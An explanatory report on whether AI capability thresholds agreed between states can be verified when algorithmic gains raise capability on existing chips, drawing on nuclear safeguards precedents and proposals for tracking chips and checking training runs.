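# Can AI capability thresholds agreed between states be verified when software gains raise capability on existing hardware?

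## What states would agree to, and what verifying it would mean

An AI capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system that the parties to an agreement promise not to exceed, or to exceed only after taking certain steps. Verification means judging from evidence whether another party is keeping that promise. Much of the thinking about AI verification begins with hardware, because training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Software is harder to inspect, and it keeps improving, so the same chips produce more capable systems each year.

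Suppose two rival states agree that neither will build a model able to automate AI research until both have put agreed safeguards in place. The worry is that such a model could help build its successor faster than anyone could check the result. Each state declares its data centres and lets the other's inspectors in. For a year the inspectors find nothing wrong. The number of chips holds steady, no undeclared building draws power, and nobody runs a larger training job than before. During that year a team in one state finds a better training method, applies it on the existing chips, and produces a model that can run research projects unaided. That state has crossed the threshold even though the inspectors' reports were all correct. It could have done so by accident, because the team may not know what its model can do until somebody tests it.

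The case is simplified but plausible. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

### Three kinds of commitment

States could promise quite different things in an AI agreement, and what an inspector has to look for depends on which promise they made.

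A capability limit directly prohibits the ability that states fear. For example, states might agree that no model may carry out an AI research project from start to finish without human help, or guide a novice through making a pathogen. This is the promise the parties care about, but it is also the one most open to dispute, because someone has to decide what counts as "automating research" and then measure it in a system whose performance varies with the tools and instructions users give it.

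An input limit restricts what goes into a model. The parties might agree that no data centre may hold more than 100,000 advanced chips, or that no single training run may use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. An amount of computation used in place of a capability threshold is called a compute threshold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, points out that computing power is physical and measurable, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. This makes computing power more practical to limit, but it is only a proxy for capability. A state can respect the limit and still obtain the feared ability, as in the case above, or breach it with a large, inefficient model that poses no threat.

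A rule of conduct prescribes steps that a state must follow. For example, a state might have to notify the others before starting a large training run, test the finished model for dangerous abilities, and wait ninety days before using it while the others review the results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme of this type, in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power check for the notice before they grant access. A missing notice is easier to establish than a model's level of ability. But the rule sets no cap, so a state that has completed the steps can go ahead. The rule also needs a trigger, which has to be either a capability or an input. If the duty to declare begins at a certain size of training run, a team that gets the same result from a smaller run does not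 have to declare it.

Real agreements would probably mix the three. In the opening case, the two states promised a capability limit with a rule of conduct attached (safeguards first). Their inspectors missed the violation because they checked an input instead of what the states had promised.

That gap would be hard to avoid with present methods. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's examples of what can be verified now or soon include the amount and location of computing power, how its owners divide it between training and use, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety-testing protocols. These examples cover inputs and conduct, but not a model's level of capability. The Board also observes that even developers find it difficult to verify many properties of advanced models directly.

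### The diplomatic position in late 2026

In 2026 AI industry leaders took up an idea previously advanced in petitions, deliberately slowing AI, under the name "pacing". Amodei defines pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, rather than as a halt to training. The September essay proposes three steps. First, companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a proposal for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement,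 meaning AI that builds its own successors. This comes close to the threshold in the opening case, but it would be domestic law rather than a treaty. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, report that the heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slower pace. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that fixes it permanently in second place, so the United States will have to apply pressure to get a mutual one.

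Governments have gone much less far, and as of late November 2026 no capability threshold between the United States and China was in force. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and on a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue covers methods of testing models before release but includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, cited in AsiaOne's *Trump,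 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule governs how AI is used, regardless of how capable the system is. Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" but added that "we didn't get into the definition", in an interview quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, which binds no state to another. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page text that calls for four layers of controls and auditing and that Trump termed "morally binding". It creates no legal obligation, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

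### How computation turns into capability

A chip count can be accurate and still miss a violation, for reasons that depend on how developers make and use a model. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous quantity of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In the next stage, post-training, developers reward the model for solving problems or show it examples of good answers, which draws out and adds abilities such as writing working software. Using the finished model is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, but it does take computation, and a model often does better on a hard problem when its user lets it compute for longer.

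The unit for all of this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication of two numbers. Engineers also rate a chip by its FLOP per second, which is a speed; the size of a training run is a total. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose they run for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds) and achieve 40% of their rated speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The total is

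10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.6 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector who knows the number of chips, their type and how long they ran can calculate the maximum size of the run without seeing the model.

What the inspector cannot get from this sum is how much capability the operations bought. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of computation yields, relative to some reference date. It rises when researchers find better designs for the model, better training procedures or better ways to select data. The usual way to combine it with physical computation is

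E = A × C

where C is the computation actually performed, in FLOP; A is algorithmic efficiency, set to 1 at the reference date; and E is effective compute, the number of FLOP that would have been necessary to get the same result with the methods of the reference date. If A is 2, one operation now does the work that two did then.

In the opening case, suppose that a model able to automate AI research would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with the methods available on the day of signature. The parties cap training runs at 10²⁶, a tenth of that, and consider themselves safe. On the first day A = 1, so the largest permitted run gives E = 10²⁶. Once A reaches 10, the same run gives E = 10²⁷ and crosses the threshold without any additional chips. This would take about 3.3 years if A doubled every year (2³·³ ≈ 10), or about 20 months if it doubled twice a year. C has grown fast too. The UN Scientific Advisory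 Board estimates that training computation at the frontier has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Chip inspection can help the parties verify C, but they would still have to guess at A.

The formula is a simplification, and a treaty drafter should not rely on it too heavily. A varies with the ability and the scale being measured, since an innovation may help with mathematics but do little for biology, or help only in very large runs. Post-training can greatly improve a particular skill with little computation, which appears in the equation as a jump in A. And when C stands for training computation, it leaves out computation at inference. A state could keep every training run under the cap and still get more out of the resulting model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together.

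### Four tests of verification

An agreement may be called "verifiable" even if inspectors could check only part of it. Four tests show more exactly what a proposed method achieves.

1. What does the inspector observe? Chips in a building, electricity use, a log of computing jobs, a model's answers to a set of problems and an engineer's testimony are all different observations, and each has its own ways of going wrong.
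2. How strongly does the observation bear on the forbidden thing? One can express this as a ratio, the probability of making the observation if the state is violating the agreement divided by the probability of making it if the state is complying. At a ratio of 1 the observation is worthless as evidence, however accurate it may be.
3. Is detection timely? The other parties need to find the violation early enough to respond before it pays off.
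4. What secrets does the observation expose? A state may refuse an inspection that would reveal its military work or hand its rival a trade secret.

The chip count in the opening case easily passes the first test but fails the second. Inspectors are almost equally likely to find no new chips whether or not a state's researchers have just made a breakthrough, so the ratio is close to 1. If the parties had instead been worried about a secret data centre, the same kind of inspection might have provided strong evidence. The value of an observation therefore depends on how a party might break the agreement.

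Breakout time is how long a state needs to go from permitted activity to the forbidden result. Verification is timely only if the other parties can detect a violation and respond within that time. If inspectors visit every three months and the other parties need six months to agree on a response, a state with a breakout time of four months can finish before they act, even if every visit works perfectly. A state that breaks out by improving its software does not need to build a factory or smuggle chips, so it skips some of the slow, visible stages. Late detection also has limited value, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy and hide.

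The fourth test is in tension with the second, because observations close to the model tend to be the most informative and are also the ones that governments and companies will most want to refuse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns of a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which even crude measurements, such as the location or capacity of computers, could reveal other strategically sensitive information.

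A verification method can also err in two ways, by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm against a state that has complied, and a method that rarely makes one error may often make the other. For example, if 20 of 1,000 large training runs produce a model over the threshold, an indicator that flags 80% of violations and 5% of lawful runs will catch 16 violations and miss 4. It will also flag 49 of the 980 lawful runs, so about three in four of its alarms will be false. Suppose the parties then require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and the indicator flags only 1% of lawful runs but only half of the violations. False alarms fall to about 10, but missed violations rise from 4 to 10. Changing how much evidence is required reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, inspectors need an observation that better distinguishes violations from lawful runs.

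A missed violation may give one state an advantage that its rivals cannot undo. A false alarm can wreck an agreement that everyone was honouring, or push a state into racing because it believes its rival already is. The most direct way for a state to disprove a false accusation about software is to open up the model and the research behind it, which is what it most wanted to keep private.

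## What nuclear inspectors can count, and what they cannot

Plans for AI inspection often borrow from nuclear inspection, the most developed system states have for checking one another's use of a dangerous technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the main inspecting body, check whether the nuclear material in a state's reactors, factories and stores matches the state's records. They don't try to judge whether its government wants a bomb. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) matter most, because a state can make a bomb from either without putting it through a reactor or enriching it further.

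### How material accountancy works

The method resembles a shop's stocktaking. The state first declares each facility, its layout and the material it holds. The operator then keeps a ledger for each "material balance area", a section of the plant where it can measure whatever enters and leaves. Inspectors compare the ledger with the material itself. They weigh containers, use detectors to pick up the neutrons and gamma rays that nuclear material gives off, and send small samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras record whether anyone has moved it, so inspectors need not measure everything again. At the end of the accounting period, usually about a year, the operator takes a full inventory, inspectors verify it, and they work out the balance:

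MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

Here PB is the beginning inventory, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the ending inventory. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for".

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 100 kg, takes in 800 kg, ships out 790 kg and finds 106 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so 4 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may come from plutonium stuck in pipes or from measurement error rather than theft. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives the expected uncertainty in such a balance as 1% at a plant of this type and 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant. One per cent of 800 kg is 8 kg, so a 4 kg gap is within the expected uncertainty. At a plant ten times as large, the uncertainty would be about 80 kg. Accounting is much tighter where the material comes in separate items, such as complete fuel assemblies.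 There, nothing should be missing, and inspectors investigate any discrepancy.

A state can cheat by removing amounts of nuclear material small enough to stay within the measurement error, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. It can also work at an undeclared site, where inspectors have no records to check. Inspectors discovered undeclared material and activities in some countries in the early 1990s, and the IAEA responded with reforms that led to the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access. Since then, the IAEA has tried to establish that declarations are complete as well as correct.

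### A quantity and a clock

Safeguards agreements commit the IAEA to "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in the IAEA Bulletin. Both "timely" and "significant" have numerical definitions.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon if it had everything else ready. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets goals for detection time that roughly follow these conversion times. The goals apply in countries where the agency has not yet concluded that everything has been declared.

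| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides and other pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

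Detection is timely if inspectors notice the loss of one significant quantity before the state could have turned it into weapon parts. This standard is loose, because a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit could finish the parts weeks before the next one. The 2001 glossary also allows for missed violations and false alarms. When inspectors plan how many items to sample, they aim for a 90% chance of detection where they want high assurance and 20% where they accept low assurance. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less.

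The quantities partly reflect the IAEA's budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that 8 kg of plutonium is not the minimum for a bomb and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

### Counting weapons, and the 1963 test-ban talks

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited finished weapons instead of material. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those out of service. The two sides exchanged lists that gave every missile an identifying number. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, in which its inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide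 their design. Russia suspended its part in these arrangements a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Counting was enough to verify New START because the parties had agreed to numerical limits. A more accurate missile still counted as one missile, so neither side had to measure how good the other's weapons were. An AI capability threshold limits how good a system can be, so verifying it requires more than counting.

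In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the two sides disagreed largely over how many on-site inspections to allow each year, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay that argues for exchanging warnings about AI training. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States asked for seven. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit, and every visit was also a chance to spy. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which would have required the inspections. States could do the same with AI by agreeing on whatever is easy to observe and leaving out the activity that worries them most.

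### Does AI meet the conditions for nuclear inspection?

Nuclear accountancy is possible because nuclear material is scarce and gives off a physical signature, a bomb needs a known minimum of it, and turning it into a bomb takes time.

AI comes closest to meeting the condition of scarcity. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor. Advanced chips are also hard to make, and inspectors can count them. But the finished AI system is a set of weights, which its owner can easily copy. The balance equation assumes that material is conserved, so if someone takes 8 kg of plutonium, the remaining stock is 8 kg short. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a ledger of models would still balance after someone diverted a copy of the most dangerous one.

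AI also has a weaker physical signature than nuclear material. Detectors can pick up plutonium's radiation through the wall of a container. A data centre draws power and gives off heat whether or not the training run inside is lawful, and a drive that holds a dangerous model looks like any other drive.

No one knows a minimum quantity for AI. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and on the skill of the designer, and the IAEA still plans its inspections around uranium figures from 1980, according to an article that Moore quotes. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so parties that set a "significant quantity" in FLOP would have to keep lowering it and monitor ever smaller training runs. Similarly, a lower plutonium figure would require the IAEA to inspect more often.

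A large pretraining run takes weeks or months, which is comparable to the conversion times in the table. Post-training can add an ability much faster, and a developer who already has a capable model may only need to connect it to better tools. The IAEA can estimate conversion times because the chemistry and metalworking are well understood, but nobody could draw up a reliable table of how long it takes to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one.

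### Better centrifuges in the same hall

One part of nuclear control does deal with technical improvement. A centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest. Each machine achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them together. Engineers measure their output in separative work units. Breakout time, in this setting, is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and a rough formula for it is

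T = W / (N × p)

where W is the work required, N is the number of machines and p is the work each one does in a year. To get one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units. Iran's basic machine, the IR-1, does roughly one unit a year, so 5,000 of them would take about a year. With a machine five times as good, the same number in the same hall would take ten weeks. N plays the part that physical computation plays in AI and p the part of algorithmic efficiency, so an inspector who only counts machines would miss the change.

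The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, limited both Iran's centrifuges and its enriched uranium. For ten years, Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. For fifteen years, it could not enrich above 3.67% uranium-235 or hold more than 300 kg of the enriched gas, because a state that starts from partly enriched uranium has already done most of the enrichment needed for a weapon. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced centrifuge models with uranium, in small numbers and without accumulating the enriched uranium they produced. Inspectors also monitored the manufacture of centrifuge rotors. Before the deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at two to three months. They intended the limits to extend it to at least a year.

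The limits held for about three years. The United States withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in stages. It installed advanced centrifuges and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60%, and by 2024 American officials estimated its breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. The deal ended for political reasons rather than because inspection failed, which is some evidence that a limit on technical improvement can work while the parties want it to. Such a limit is also hard to restore, because even if Iran had dismantled its new machines, its engineers would still have known how to build them.

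AI differs from enrichment in how improvements come into use. A better centrifuge design has no effect on breakout time until a factory makes thousands of precise rotors and technicians install and connect them, which takes months or years and gives inspectors several chances to notice. A better training algorithm only requires running a new program on existing chips, and p rises for every machine at once. AI research is also harder to detect. Iran's engineers had to test centrifuges with uranium at sites under inspection, whereas AI researchers can run an experiment among thousands of ordinary jobs in the same data centre.

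### When access reveals too much

Inspectors under the Iran deal monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the high explosives a nuclear bomb needs. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this as a sensible compromise, because inspectors on a base might learn not only whether Iran was complying but also what to target in a future war. Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason states seldom limit their arms.

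Their mathematical model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. Under a deal, the first state has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here k is the cost of one attempt to arm, and λ is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. W is what the cheating state can expect once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and S is the benefit of the deal that the watching state can offer as a reward. The discount factor δ is a little below 1. The left side is the reward that the cheating state expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

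In an invented example where S is 10, W − V is 40, k is 1 and δ is ignored, an attempt with a 10% chance of success is deterred as long as monitoring detects at least 22% of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, monitoring has to detect about 63%. Faster software progress would have the same effect on an AI agreement, because it makes a secret attempt more likely to succeed. It also makes the attempt cheaper, since the cheat needs no new plant, and harder for hardware inspection to detect. The model also assumes that a successful attempt becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants to show its strength. A state with a forbidden AI model might prefer to use it quietly. If it could do so and keep the benefits of the deal, the required detection rate would rise from about 63% to about 88%.

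More inspection would address the problems described so far, but Coe and Vaynman's second condition limits how much is possible. If inspectors learn too much, the watching state may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. The other state will foresee this and refuse to let them in. A deal is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely reveal enough to deter cheating.

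Coe and Vaynman's leading example is Iraq in the 1990s. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, who lived in the palaces large enough to conceal such work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting his domestic opponents. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive visits, and the United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between inspections and the regime's security. That claim is rather strong, since by their own account the United States was also trying to overthrow the regime, and it might have wanted to do so even after perfect inspections. The case better supports the narrower point that a state with no active weapons programme may behave exactly like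 one that is cheating.

The conflict between verification and secrecy is sharper for AI. To find out whether a model can automate research, inspectors would at least have to test it at length, and they might need its weights or the code that trained it. An inspector can confirm that a store contains 8 kg of plutonium without taking any of it, but one who learns which training method took a model over the threshold can take that method home, and it will work on their own country's chips.

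### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies this conflict affects most. It rates 24 military technologies, nearly all with civilian counterparts, on two properties. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. "Integration" is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and so how many other secrets an inspector might come across.

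Long-range missiles became easy to limit in the 1970s, when the superpowers moved them into silos that looked nothing like the launch pads of space rockets. Warships are spread widely through navies but are easy to recognise, so states could limit them between the world wars without inspections. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Verification therefore requires close inspection, but nuclear sites are separate from most other activity, so inspectors learn little else there. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors might steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but raised no fears about the rest of their defences. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widespread, such as cyber weapons and drones, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Attempts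 to limit them nearly always failed. The one exception, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems.

They place AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, and because AI will be built into everything else, so states will fear what an inspector could infer. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, and they accept that this means responding only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for rules about AI in weapons, but it suits a threshold on automated AI research badly, because by the time the effects are visible the state may already have a much stronger successor system.

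Inspectors need to distinguish military from civilian use only if the agreement allows one and forbids the other. A capability threshold could instead apply to every model, whoever owns it. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s and 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles and so avoided having to tell army trucks from farm trucks. They would have lost the vehicles' civilian value, and the civilian loss from restricting AI could also be very large. Inspectors would still have to tell a model above the threshold from one below it.

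A technical reply to the worry about secrets is that inspectors can learn one fact without learning the rest. When negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans dropped their demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere", partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They proposed instead a sensor at the gate of one production plant, which would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal nothing about the design of the others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a comparable approach for AI, using special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can analyse secret data without exposing it. Even assuming rapid algorithmic progress and sensitive military use, they think states could verify rules about data-centre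 computation after a few years of serious effort, though not today. This approach addresses the worry about secrets better than the worry about software, because a state can obey a rule about computation while its AI systems become more capable. In November 2026, a group that included American and Chinese researchers still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

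Others think the technical problem comes second. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must first be open, at least in principle, to a deal. The missile treaty suggests that willingness can change faster than technology. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders refused inspections on the grounds that they were a cover for spying. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on memoirs and Politburo records, recount that by 1987 the Soviet leadership had decided that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that letting the Americans see it would do little harm.

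## What monitoring of computing power can show

Suppose both governments are willing, and the rule they want to check is that neither may put more than 10²⁶ FLOP into a single training run. No instrument reads off that total. Inspectors have to infer it from the chips, in four steps:

1. Find the chips that already exist.
2. Keep track of them, and of every new chip, so that none goes missing.
3. Establish what work the chips did.
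4. Add up that work and show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, even a perfect record of what the registered chips did proves little if 50,000 other chips were never registered.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers this chain in the most detail. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. They assume that leaders strongly want an agreement, but that a state might still spend billions of dollars secretly breaking it.

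### How many hidden chips would matter

The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Scher and Thiergart give 40% as an illustrative figure for how much of its rated speed a chip achieves during training. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one chip contributes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP a year.

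On these assumptions, about 80 chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and about 8,000 can reach 10²⁶. Reaching 10²⁶ in three months takes about 32,000. A state needs fewer chips if it takes longer, or if it has newer chips or better engineers. A cautious inspector might therefore assume that chips run at their full rated speed, in which case about 3,200 would be enough to reach 10²⁶ in a year.

The lower the parties set the limit on training runs, the smaller the hidden stock of chips that could be used to break it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four of them would ban training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table compares such limits with the world's stock of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, a count by the research group Epoch AI that the paper cites.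 It treats every chip as an H100.

| Limit on one run | Chips that reach it in a year | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.004% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 0.4% |

These margins are much tighter than the 1% uncertainty in a plutonium plant's accounts. A 1% error in the world's chip count would be about 200,000 chips, enough for 25 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in a year. Inspectors can at least count chips one by one, so most errors will come from undeclared chips.

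### Finding the chips that exist

In the simplest method, each state declares its data centres and lists the chips in them, and inspectors visit to check a random sample against the list. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up both the declarations and the inspections in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

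Inspecting declared sites is only reliable if the declarations are complete, and nobody kept a central register while companies were buying millions of chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to a mixture of small and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of these and leave around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for 130 runs at the 10²⁶ limit. Most of the missing chips are probably doing ordinary work for ordinary firms, so this is a rough ceiling on what a state could be hiding, not an estimate. Inspectors who know who owns the chips may still not know where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers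 only large ones, accounts for 15% of the world's chips.

States can also search for undeclared buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gives off the same amount of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The site takes up 2,000 square metres, and such equipment is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings with less than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because 1,000 chips can be cooled with air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

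Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, provided nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence for that figure is thin, because it comes from one test of a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If a state is actively concealing a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that it holds between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

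A search is useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because 80,000 chips in one place are hard to hide. It is marginally useful for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. For 10²⁴ FLOP it is almost useless, because satellite images would look the same whether or not 80 forbidden chips were running in a basement.

Training can also be distributed across several data centres, which work on the same model and exchange results over a network. Google trained its Gemini models this way, using its own fast connections. In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that distributed training will be almost as efficient as training at one site. If so, inspectors cannot exempt a data centre just because it is too small for a large training run by itself.

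Scher and Thiergart would track chips first and data centres second. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who started with buildings would spend much of their time in the wrong ones, including some that belong to intelligence services. A site with 5,000 H100s would also be hard to spot by its power use, because it draws only about 6 megawatts, as much as about 5,500 American homes.

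### Keeping track of new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors. Three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories for cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and check that it arrives at a monitored data centre. They could then keep checking samples of the chips until the owner destroys them.

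Koopmanschap and Barten judge that such a system would be technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production, and a secret factory able to make frontier chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. Their judgment assumes that the supply chain stays narrow and that its host governments cooperate. An agreement between the United States and China would also need access to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze such political obstacles or how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

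Once a chip is in a data centre, cameras and guarded exits can show whether anyone removes it. A less intrusive option is to estimate the chip's location by timing its replies to messages from several servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so if someone extracted the key, a different machine could reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined state, and in 2024 they estimated that a working system was two to four years away.

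Governments could practise some of these checks by enforcing existing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes methods they could introduce within about a year. It rates video tours of a data centre, with an auditor directing the camera, as relatively established, and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as novel.

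### Establishing what the chips did

Training a model and answering users' questions use the same basic arithmetic, so an inspector looking at busy chips cannot tell which they are doing. Reading the operator's code would often show which, but few governments would allow that, so most research on monitoring is about how to find out without exposing code or weights.

**Re-running a sample.** During training, the operator's software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The operator declares the checkpoints along with the data, code and settings. Inspectors then pick stretches of the run at random, repeat the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This takes only a fraction of the original computing power. If 5% of the declared stretches were false, checking 60 at random would catch at least one about 95% of the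 time.

An honest repeat of the declared work may not match the original exactly, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that a state might also fake a record of training that never took place, which inspectors would need further tests to detect. A successful match shows that the declared work happened, but it doesn't rule out undeclared work.

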